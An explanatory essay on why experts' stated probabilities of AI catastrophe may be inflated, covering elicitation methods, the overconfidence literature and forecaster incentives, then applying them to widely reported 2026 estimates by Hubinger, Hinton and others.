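# Inflated Confidence in Stated Probabilities and the Elicitation Methods That Detect It

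## What it means for a stated probability to be inflated

A stated probability is inflated when the speaker has shifted it from what they privately believe toward the position they are known for. Someone known for worrying about a danger may state a higher probability than they would act on. The term also covers a lower number stated by someone known for dismissing the danger. The problem is most serious where past cases cannot be counted, because decision-makers then have little besides expert opinion to go on. One such subject is catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who discuss it share estimates of P(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, though they define the disaster differently.

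### Degrees of belief

Every P(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes that AI will cause a catastrophe, given the evidence that person has. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of P(doom), contrasts such estimates with a frequency that the London merchant John Graunt calculated in 1662. Graunt used parish records to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Estimates of AI catastrophe have no such records behind them.

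Philosophers have tried to make degrees of belief measurable by treating them as prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the classic version, from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. Your probability for an event is p if p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A person who believes an event has a 5% chance would pay five cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it happens, and would sell the ticket for the same price.

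Private belief here means something close to that price, the probability a person would act on if nobody else saw the answer. A person can honestly hold more than one probability for the same event. In the online discussion *When people ask for your P(doom)*, participants distinguish an "inside view", which comes from a person's own reasoning alone, from "betting odds", which also take account of everything else the person knows, such as the views of other informed people. An expert whose own model gives 20%, but who would act on 5% after allowing for colleagues' disagreement, has not misled anyone by saying 20%, provided the question asked for the inside view. One commenter in the discussion says that much of the time they instead give a "signaling answer", which is neither their true estimate nor a bet they would make.

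Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, who say 17% about hundreds of things and see roughly 17% of them happen. Because calibration is measured over many forecasts, nobody can check it for a single estimate of the probability of human extinction.

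Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting a person's probability. The plan covers the wording, the response scale (the form of the answer, such as a percentage or "1 in X"), the audience and the reward. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a workshop that the statistician Anthony O'Hagan ran in 2014 for a UK government health project. Five experts first wrote down, privately, their estimates of how many long-term illnesses people over 85 would have in 2035. They then discussed their differences, and the written record left out who had said what. *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions* (Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan, 2005) calls an elicitation successful if it faithfully represents the person's opinion, even when the opinion is wrong. Inflation is a failure by that standard, whatever turns out to be true about AI.

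### Two experts who agree

Suppose two experts both privately believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%. One, known as a worrier, states 20%, and the other, known as a sceptic, states 0.1%. A listener would conclude that they disagree by a factor of 200, although they don't disagree at all. Gaps of that size occur in practice. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group gave 25% and a group of "skeptics" gave 0.1%. We can't tell from that gap alone how much of the difference was belief.

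Which of the two invented experts inflates more depends on the scale. In percentage points, the worried expert has moved three times as far. But an estimate can fall at most 5 points below 5%, so percentage points make even large relative changes there look small. Log-odds show those changes more clearly. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), so 5% is odds of 1 to 19, 20% is 1 to 4, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these ratios, about −2.94, −1.39 and −6.91.

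| | Private belief | Stated probability | Shift in percentage points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 5% | 20% | +15 | +1.56 |
| Dismissive expert | 5% | 0.1% | −4.9 | −3.96 |

Which column to use depends on the purpose. An official who multiplies the probability by the expected damage should use percentage points, and by that measure the worried expert distorts the result more. Log-odds better show how much evidence a speaker implies they have. Justifying a move from 5% to 20% requires evidence about 4.75 times as likely to turn up if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The dismissive expert implies much stronger evidence, because justifying a move from 5% to 0.1% requires evidence about 53 times as likely to turn up if catastrophe is *not* coming as if it is.

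Averaging the stated probabilities doesn't tell the listener what the experts believe either. Both believe 5%, but the plain average of 20% and 0.1% is about 10%, and averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 1.6%.

The two shifts also differ in how certain they make the speaker sound. Privately, each expert is 95% sure that there will be no catastrophe. The worried expert states a 20% chance of catastrophe, and so claims to be only 80% sure that there won't be one. The dismissive expert claims to be 99.9% sure. Someone who checks for inflation by looking for people who sound too certain will catch the dismissive expert but miss the worried one.

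A stated probability also does not show how firmly the speaker holds it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people attending a talk at Harvard University to estimate the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment and, separately, to rate their confidence in that estimate. Before the talk, the median estimate was in the 40–60% band. The same 89 people's confidence ratings averaged 2.72 on a scale from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (a firm, unchangeable view).

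### Honest errors that look similar

Suppose a third expert states 20% and privately believes 20%, but events this expert rates at 20% happen only 5% of the time. The number is as far off as the worried expert's, but the error is miscalibration rather than inflation. Such miscalibration is common for rare events. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites studies in which people overestimated their risk of getting cancer, of being injured in a terrorist attack and of dying in the coming year. Few of those people had a public position to defend, so a high number for a rare event is weak evidence of inflation on its own.

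Psychologists have a large literature on overconfidence, and it is tempting to file inflation under it. Moore and Healy show that researchers have used the word for errors that don't even go together:

- *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, or have a better chance of success than you have. A student who believes he got five quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated his score.
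- *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking you are better than other people, as when a student guesses that her score is the best in the class and half the class beat her.
- *Overprecision* is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance while also placing themselves below others, so evidence of one error is only weak evidence of another. An AI expert could sincerely overrate their record as a forecaster, wrongly think they forecast better than the rival camp, or give too narrow a range of dates for some future capability. The worried and dismissive experts, by contrast, may have sensible private beliefs.

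A single probability also makes it hard to tell overestimation from overprecision. In most studies of overestimation, people answer a question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then state how likely they are to be right. Moore and Healy point out that someone who is too sure of that answer has both overestimated their performance and been overprecise, so the data can't separate the two errors.

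Inflated confidence isn't always easy to distinguish from a response to pressure. O'Hagan suggests that people presented as experts may feel pressure to prove their expertise by giving narrower ranges than their knowledge justifies, while others may widen theirs because they fear the consequences of being wrong. A researcher scoring those ranges would record overprecision in the first group and underprecision in the second. If O'Hagan is right, the scores would partly reflect what the experts were willing to state, not just what they believed.

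The form of the question can also partly determine the number someone states. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, asked 5,366 Dutch adults for the chances of dying, catching flu and other health events. They randomly assigned respondents to type a percentage or click on a line running from 0% to 100%, and those who clicked gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. Random assignment rules out a difference in belief between the groups, and the respondents had no obvious reputation at stake.

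### Why inflation has to be inferred

We can't measure inflation by subtracting a person's private belief from the stated probability, because we can't observe that belief. Asking what the person really thinks only produces a second stated probability. Bets don't fully solve this problem, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a bettor may have reason to misrepresent an opinion or to feign one. Its *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* also concede that a bet can't draw out a person's probability for an event that nobody could verify. Bets on extinction have the further problem that a winner would have no use for the payout. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in the UK placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

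Paying people for accuracy has a related weakness. Proper scoring rules are payment formulas under which a person who cares only about the expected payment does best by reporting what they believe. But Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) observe in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* that people may also have other aims, and that these can distort their answers. For example, an expert whose standing depends on being the worried one has a reason besides money to state a high probability.

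What a questioner can do is change one condition of the question while the evidence stays the same, and watch the answer. The condition may be the wording, the audience, the reward, or the horizon (how far ahead the question looks). A longer horizon gives an event more time to happen, so there the test is whether the answers fit together, and not whether they are equal. Four sources of a stated number lead to different expectations:

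| Main source of the number | What should move it |
|---|---|
| Private belief | New evidence or argument; little else |
| Inflation | A change of audience or reward, with the answer moving toward the speaker's known position when that position is at stake and back when it isn't |
| Response scale | A change of format, in worried and dismissive people alike |
| No settled belief | Almost any change, in no steady direction |

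Suppose the worried expert says 20% on a public panel and 7% in an anonymous survey the same week, while the dismissive expert goes from 0.1% to 3%. Inflation is a good explanation, but the answers could also differ because anonymous respondents take less care. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out inflation either, because some people will want to be consistent with a number they have already published.

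The comparison fails when several conditions change together. After the Harvard talk, in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and confidence rose too. Kestin and Soares read the rise in confidence as a further sign that people had changed their minds. They may be right, but the audience had not only heard new arguments but also spent an hour in a room where a high number was the expected answer, and pressure to agree could have raised both figures. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that an anonymous survey reduces it without removing it.

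### People with no settled number

All of this assumes that people have a private number from which the stated one can differ, and some may not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, takes the danger seriously, yet in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* he warns that forcing intuitions into rough log-odds "may do violence to your own mind". The betting account makes the same assumption. A person with a vague opinion may buy a ticket only below two cents and sell it only above fifteen, in which case no single fair price exists.

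There is good evidence that vague opinions are common, at least among the general public. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) asked older Americans, who had no group to please with their answers, for their chance of developing dementia. They then asked whether the number was exact or approximate, and let those who had approximated give a range instead. Nearly half of the respondents had only a range in mind, and the median range was 20 percentage points wide. A sizeable share gave a range that did not include their own first answer.

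Someone like this would give different numbers when the same question was reworded, and the numbers would be as likely to go up as down. They might also answer 50% by default. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attribute the surplus of 50% answers in surveys to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to mean that they don't know.

Even an expert whose stated probability is steady may know very little. Lohn shows this by splitting an opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, with the parts adding up to 1. An expert with 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has no ignorance, while an expert with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 is almost entirely ignorant. Both would state a probability of 25%, because in each case the certainty that a catastrophe will happen is a quarter of the total certainty.

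The objection is a serious one for the worried expert's 20%. The gap between 5% and 20% is no wider than the median range in the dementia survey, so a person whose honest range runs from 2% to 25% could state either number without lying. Their answer can still be biased if they pick from the top of their range when allies are listening and from the middle when nobody is. In that case they are choosing the number to protect their reputation, and changing the audience can reveal this. A questioner should ask for the range as well as the number.

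## Why people state more than they believe

People who pick the top of their honest range when allies are listening presumably expect to gain something, perhaps the listeners' respect, an advantage over other forecasters, or a policy they want. These motives don't all lead people to raise their estimates, and several explain the dismissive expert's 0.1% better than the worried expert's 20%.

### What listeners reward

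*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. In all three, the students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a reasonably well calibrated one. In the last experiment, an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Stone said in a Wake Forest University announcement that people do this "even when that is not the case".

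Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen asked in the title of a 2001 paper why p = .90 is better than p = .70. They suggested that extreme probabilities make for sharper contrasts, especially when only two outcomes are possible (cited in Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013, *Cheap talk and credibility*). Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can act on a 90% chance of rain with less thought than on a 70% chance.

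But only the dismissive one of the two invented experts sounds surer after inflating. If listeners rewarded only definite answers, inflating would hurt the worried expert.

Listeners also reward bold predictions, meaning those far from what everyone already expects. McKenzie and Amin (2002), in *When wrong predictions provide more support than right ones*, found that people often took an incorrect bold prediction as better support for a forecaster than a correct timid one. This can be good reasoning. Suppose July highs in a town are almost always near 30°C. A forecaster who knows nothing can say 30 every day and usually be right. Another forecaster says 39, and the temperature reaches 37. If guessers say 39 on one day in a hundred, and knowledgeable forecasters say it on a quarter of the days that reach 37, then a knowledgeable forecaster is 25 times as likely as a guesser to make this wrong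 forecast.

Wanting to seem bold better explains the case of the worried expert. Most people don't expect humanity to end, so 20% is a bold estimate in front of the general public, though at a meeting of people who fear AI the bold estimate would be 0.1%. The weather forecaster earned credit because a bold forecast came close on an unusual day. But nobody can check how accurate a probability of extinction was, so any credit a listener gives for boldness depends only on the number stated.

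Confident people may gain status as well as trust. *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (Cameron Anderson and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies in which overconfidence led to higher status in groups, and two more in which a desire for status made people more overconfident. The studies mainly examined overplacement, the belief that one is better than others. Overplacement is different from misstating a probability, though both can make a speaker look competent.

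A related preference is for being exactly right. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports 16 studies of point estimates, such as a single number for tomorrow's high temperature. He finds that people typically have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that going from right to off by one matters more to them than going from off by one to off by two. As a result, they often predict the single most likely outcome. In one example, a skewed random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with a mean of 3.2, a median of 4 and a most likely value of 5. Someone who wants to keep squared errors small should say 3.2, but someone who wants to be exactly right should say 5. A listener who hears "5" can't tell what the speaker believes without knowing how much the speaker minds errors of different sizes.

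An expert who names the year when AI will reach some level may be giving the year they think most likely. If they also see a long tail of later possibilities, that year will be earlier than the average year implied by their beliefs. A listener who mistakes the answer for an average will wrongly think the expert exaggerated.

Dietvorst did not study probabilities, but the same preference would push both experts to state lower ones. If the error is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for catastrophe, 0 for none), someone who believes 5% and has diminishing sensitivity to error does best by stating 0%, which they expect to be exactly right 95% of the time. A wish to be exactly right might therefore be part of the dismissive expert's motive, but it can't explain why someone who believes 5% would state 20%.

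### Being informative

Not everyone who says more than they believe is after credit. A forecast that the next election will take place "at some point this century" is accurate but useless, and a helpful speaker will accept some risk of error to say something more specific. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster modelled this trade-off in 1995. In their model, people judge a range by adding two penalties:

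|t − m| / g + α ln g

Here t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. A lower total is better. The first term penalises error relative to g, and the second penalises vagueness, with α as the weight a person gives to vagueness.

Suppose an event happens in 2033. One forecaster had said 2028–2030 and another had said 2025–2065. With α = 1, the narrow range scores 4/2 + ln 2, or about 2.7, and the wide range scores 12/40 + ln 40, or about 4.0. The lower score wins, so the narrow range beats the wide one even though only the wide one included 2033. The narrow range would lose only if α were below about 0.57, which would mean the listener cared a good deal less about vagueness.

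The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern apply a similar idea to guesses in *Good Guesses*. In their formula, a guess's value is its probability of being true multiplied by J^q, where q is the share of possible answers it rules out and J, which is at least 1, reflects how much the speaker values being informative. Suppose someone thinks a technology has a 40% chance of arriving in the 2030s, 25% in the 2040s, 20% in the 2050s, and 15% later or never.

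| Guess | Chance of being true | Share of answers ruled out | Value if J = 1 | Value if J = 2 | Value if J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 40% | 3/4 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 3.20 |
| 2030s or 2040s | 65% | 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 2.60 |
| 2030s, 2040s or 2050s | 85% | 1/4 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.70 |
| Any of the four | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A speaker who puts a high value on being informative will say "the 2030s" when asked when something will happen, even if they think that answer has only a 40% chance of being right. The answer is sincere as long as the listener knows it is a guess. A journalist who reports it as a confident prediction greatly overstates what the speaker believes.

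The trade-off applies less clearly to stated percentages. "20%" is no more specific than "5%", so a wish to be informative is no reason to prefer it. That wish might lead an expert with a vague opinion to give a single number, but not to pick a high one.

### When confidence costs the speaker

Confidence can also backfire when the speaker is wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) gave participants hypothetical eyewitness testimony and found that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than that of a witness who had been unsure. This seems to contradict Price and Stone, but Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how easily listeners could check whether the speaker was right.

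In one study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and others about 30% sure. Over the first five photographs, an adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. On a five-point credibility scale, high confidence raised the rating of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 but lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23.

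The second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. Participants who never learned the true weights rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20), whether or not the advice was good. They also moved an average of 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's estimate, compared with 60% for an unconfident one. Confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. In a third group, which could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

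An expert on AI catastrophe is mostly in the same position as the advisers whose accuracy nobody learned. If the catastrophe doesn't happen this year, forecasts of 20% and 0.1% could both still be right. The long wait for feedback may affect forecasters too. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites earlier work in which forecasters made stronger, more theory-driven forecasts when accuracy feedback came late.

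Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons provide a different kind of contrary evidence. In 2018 they asked whether people dislike uncertain advice in itself. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably, but they did not dislike advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from sounding confident, but not from false certainty. If they are right, an expert could get the same benefit by confidently stating a probability such as 5%.

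Claiming certainty doesn't always make a speaker seem more confident either. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich compared plain statements with statements that the speaker called certain, in nine studies with 2,784 participants. In one study, a man in a pub said that a town was 50 miles away, and another man said he was certain that a different town was 50 miles away. Most participants (58%) thought the first man was more confident. One possible reason is that people don't usually vouch for things that nobody disputes.

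When a climate scientist said "it is certain" that the sea would rise by 50 cm, 69% of participants found this more trustworthy than a colleague's plain prediction. In a later study, when the scientist said "I am certain", only 42% did. This suggests that listeners notice when a speaker seems to be insisting. These studies varied the wording around an estimate, not the probability itself, so they don't show whether 0.1% impresses people more than 5%.

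Some listeners go further and reverse the confidence heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) finds that people inclined to reflective thinking see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seems very certain. An adviser who makes several predictions can also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more. An expert who wants to impress a reflective audience therefore has some reason to avoid extreme numbers, but experts may not know this about their audiences.

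### What forecasters gain

The experiments on listeners show that people may gain by inflating their confidence, but not that anyone does so on purpose. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested whether they do more directly by comparing what people told a client with what they reported in private.

In one experiment, 362 people predicted whether stocks would finish above or below a reference price. They first stated their confidence to a client who could pay to see the prediction, and each sale improved their chance of a bonus. They then judged the same stocks privately, when honest reporting improved their chance of a bonus. They claimed more confidence to the client than in private when asked for the chance that *they* could predict the stock accurately, but their public and private answers did not differ significantly when they were asked for the chance that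 the stock would go up or down.

Van Zant then removed the reward for making a sale for some of 220 new participants. Those with the reward again inflated their confidence in public, while those without it stated slightly less confidence in public than in private. This is evidence against Yaniv and Foster's suggestion that people overstate their confidence to be informative, because the participants without a reward had the same chance to be helpful and did not inflate their confidence.

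In another experiment, advisers remained more overconfident than people who made the same predictions privately, even when confident errors hurt their sales. The advisers made ten predictions for a simulated client, and after a wrong prediction, each extra percentage point of confidence cut their odds of making the next sale by 5%. In Van Zant's survey of 94 people who give advice for a living, 37% admitted conveying more confidence than they knew was justified on an occasion when convincing someone of their expertise would benefit them, compared with 16% when it wouldn't.

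This is good evidence that people knowingly inflate their confidence, but the effects were modest. In the stock experiments, the confidence scale ran from 50% to 100%, so participants could exaggerate only by sounding more certain. The results are therefore more relevant to the dismissive expert, and they don't show whether anyone would raise a 5% estimate to 20% to please an audience.

In economic models, a forecaster's stated forecast can differ from their belief in either direction. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, compares forecasters who want to seem well informed with forecasters who compete for a prize. In both models, everyone starts with the same expectation and each forecaster then gets some private evidence. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, but one forecaster's evidence points to 6%. If the evidence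 and the shared expectation are equally reliable, the honest forecast is halfway between them, at 4%.

Take first a forecaster who wants to seem well informed, and whose listeners assume that forecasts are honest:

1. If the forecaster says 4%, listeners can work out that the evidence pointed to 6%.
2. At the end of the year, they will compare that 6% with actual growth. The smaller the gap, the better informed the forecaster will seem.
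3. The forecaster's own best guess of actual growth is 4%, so it would be better if listeners thought the evidence had pointed to 4%.
4. An honest forecaster with evidence pointing to 4% would say 3%. So this forecaster says 3%.

This incentive makes forecasters cautious, so their forecasts stay too close to what everyone expected. But listeners who understand the incentive will stop taking forecasts at face value, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become vague instead of biased. Forecasters can credibly convey something like "above average" but not an exact number.

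In the contest, only the most accurate of many forecasters wins. Moving a forecast slightly from 4%, further away from 2%, hardly reduces the chance of being right, because nearby outcomes are almost as likely. But it reduces competition, since fewer rivals forecast values far from 2%. So each forecaster gives private evidence more weight than it deserves. With very many forecasters, the weight C on private evidence solves νC² + τC − τ = 0, where τ is the precision of the private evidence and ν is the precision of the shared expectation. If the two precisions are equal, C is about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for an honest forecast.

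| Forecaster's aim | Weight on private evidence | Forecast of growth |
|---|---|---|
| To be honest | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| To seem well informed, when listeners assume honesty | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| To win a contest with many rivals | 0.62 | 4.5% |

Forecasters have an incentive to be cautious when their careers depend on a steady record, but to exaggerate when they compete for a single prize. Public debate about AI is somewhat like such a contest if journalists and conference organisers give most of their attention to the people who make the most striking claims.

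Caution can also inflate stated probabilities, depending on the audience. Suppose the worried expert believes the risk is 5% but is speaking to people who expect about 20%. An expert who moves toward the audience's expectation to seem well informed will state a number above 5%. If the same expert were competing for the attention of a public that expects almost no risk, they would exaggerate upward to stand out. The dismissive expert would state a lower number to fit in with sceptics or to stand out among the worried. So two people with the same private belief can state very different numbers to different audiences, whether they want to seem well informed or to stand out.

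Both models, though, require an outcome that shows whose forecast was close, such as the growth figures at the end of the year. Listeners can compare an expert's forecast of extinction only with their own opinions or with other experts' forecasts, which probably makes it more rewarding for the expert to agree with them.

### Exaggerating for a cause

Some experts care about their reputation mainly as a means of changing policy. Karger and colleagues consider the possibility that policy-makers ignore any risk below a "noticeability threshold", say 1%. An expert who believes there is a 0.5% chance of a disaster killing a billion people expects five million deaths on average, and may think it irresponsible to state a number that policy-makers will ignore when stating 2% would get their attention.

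A threshold of 1% gives the worried expert no reason to inflate, because 5% is already above it. It gives the dismissive expert, who may fear a costly overreaction, more reason to understate, and 0.1% is below the threshold. A threshold could explain the worried expert's 20% only if officials ignored estimates as low as 5%, or if the expert thought they did.

Karger and colleagues make three predictions about schools of thought that see threats to humanity's survival as imminent and consider it foolish to worry about long-run credibility. They predict that these groups will be the most supportive of overestimating the risks. The groups will also deny that the overestimates are strategic and insist that they are true beliefs, because they think the stakes justify deception. Finally, they will favour scoring rules that punish a missed catastrophe much more heavily than a false alarm. Karger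 and colleagues report no data that test these predictions.

These predictions would be hard to test. People who sincerely believe their estimate of 20% will also deny that it is strategic, so a denial doesn't distinguish them from people who are overstating. To show that someone supports overestimation in practice, a researcher would need to know their private belief. The prediction about scoring rules is the easiest to check, since a researcher could ask people which rule they prefer. But a sincere person might also want asymmetric scoring, because missing a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. The predictions also leave out people who believe that fear of AI will do serious harm, who could have just as much reason to understate the risk.

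Karger and colleagues agree that the two errors may not be equally bad, but they want policy-makers to allow for that after receiving an unbiased forecast. If forecasters have already allowed for it, the difference may be counted twice. Suppose an official thinks that failing to prepare for a catastrophe is five times as bad as preparing for one that never comes, and so should act if the probability is above 1/6, or about 17%. The worried expert believes 5%, adds a margin for safety, and says 20%. The official acts, although acting on a 5% chance makes sense only for someone who thinks that failing to prepare is at least 19 times as bad. The expert has replaced the official's values with their own without the official knowing.

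### Coming to believe the number

People may also persuade themselves that their inflated confidence is justified. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), in two experiments with 688 people in total. After participants took a difficult test, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. This half then privately reported more overconfident beliefs about their performance than the other half. When the researchers used noisy feedback to raise some participants' confidence, those participants became more persuasive.

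Van Zant's results point the other way. His two experiments that used stock predictions rewarded participants for answering honestly in private. The conditions that made them inflate their confidence to a client had no significant effect on what they privately reported afterwards. They knew the difference between what they believed and what they had said. But they had only given a stranger a few numbers about stocks they had no reason to care about. They didn't have to prepare a case, argue for it in person, or live with the consequences.

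At international debating competitions, organisers assign sides at random and debaters must prepare a case for theirs. In a later study at these competitions, Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele found that debaters' factual beliefs shifted toward the side they had to argue. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had heard the opposing arguments for an hour and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

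An expert who has spent ten years defending a position in public probably resembles the debaters more than Van Zant's advisers. Suppose the worried expert at first believed the probability was 5% but stated 20%, and now believes 20%. The stated number is no longer inflated, because it matches what the expert would act on. An anonymous survey or a payment for accuracy would still produce 20%. Even months of argument might not change it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, though that could also happen if both sides had good reasons for their numbers.

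Schwardmann and his colleagues could detect self-persuasion in debaters because the debaters were randomly assigned their positions. AI experts choose their own positions, often because of what they already believe. When an expert sincerely states a probability of 20%, a questioner can't tell how much of that belief led the expert to take up the cause and how much came from defending it.

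## How to read public estimates of catastrophe from AI

Most people meet an expert's estimate in a headline or a social media post, where they can't ask the expert anything. They can still work out what the number refers to, and they should do that before wondering whether the speaker inflated it. Five questions help:

1. Which event does the number describe? Human extinction, the death of most people and a permanent loss of control over AI are different events.
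2. By when? A 10% chance within ten years is a much stronger claim than a 10% chance at some point.
3. On what condition? The speaker may be assuming that somebody builds AI far more capable than people, or that governments do nothing.
4. Does the number come from the speaker's own reasoning alone, or has the speaker adjusted it for what other informed people think?
5. Who was the speaker talking to?

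A public estimate of catastrophe from AI can vary greatly depending on the outcome it covers and the conditions attached to it. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of someone building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A journalist could report either one as Christiano's P(doom). Both are conditional on somebody building AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. A reader who sees a 50% chance of that happening this century would need to roughly halve them before comparing them with an unconditional forecast.

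### Hubinger and Hinton

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think AI could kill everyone before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

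Hubinger's event, AI killing all humans, and his deadline, around September 2036, are both clear. He stated no condition. The radio station Gaydio reported that he called the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence, AI that could arise when AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. "I personally think" suggests the estimate is his own judgement, but he may have adjusted it for other people's views. He was writing for the general public in support of a colleague who had just resigned. The ">" gives only a lower bound, so someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 60% could both have written that sentence.

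Several reports changed Hubinger's claim. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), credited the estimate to Coxon. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the condition "without proper safeguards". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, moved the deadline to 2030. If the chance is the same every year, 10% by September 2036 means about 4% by the end of 2030, so her version is more than twice as strong as his. It helps to find the original words before asking the five questions.

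Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many people took Hubinger's reply as a communications blunder or as "fear marketing" by a company about to go public. The writer Cal Newport took it as a threat and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new international treaty on AI.

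Axios suggested that the alarm arose partly because people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody outside would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. If Hubinger meant only that he couldn't rule extinction out, he may not have a settled number.

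The day after Hubinger's post, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In the same interview, according to 凤凰网, he said that putting the chance at only 1% would be silly. He also said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away but now thinks it may be ten or less.

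These remarks are consistent, because someone can be unable to choose between 5% and 50% and still feel sure that 1% is too low. But Hinton was judging a number already in the news, which supports 10% less than if he had reached it without hearing it first. He had given a range of 10–20% before, but reports disagree about what it covers. TechSpot applied it in 2025 to AI taking control away from humans, while Axios applied it to extinction.

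### The highest and lowest figures

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and Shendruk list estimates from other well-known people. Most of them leave at least one of the five questions open:

| Speaker | Estimate | Event | What a reader still needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | How bad, and by when |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Human extinction | By when, and whether he is assuming that someone builds superintelligence |
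| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | What he counts as doom, and by when |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | How likely he thinks nuclear war is |

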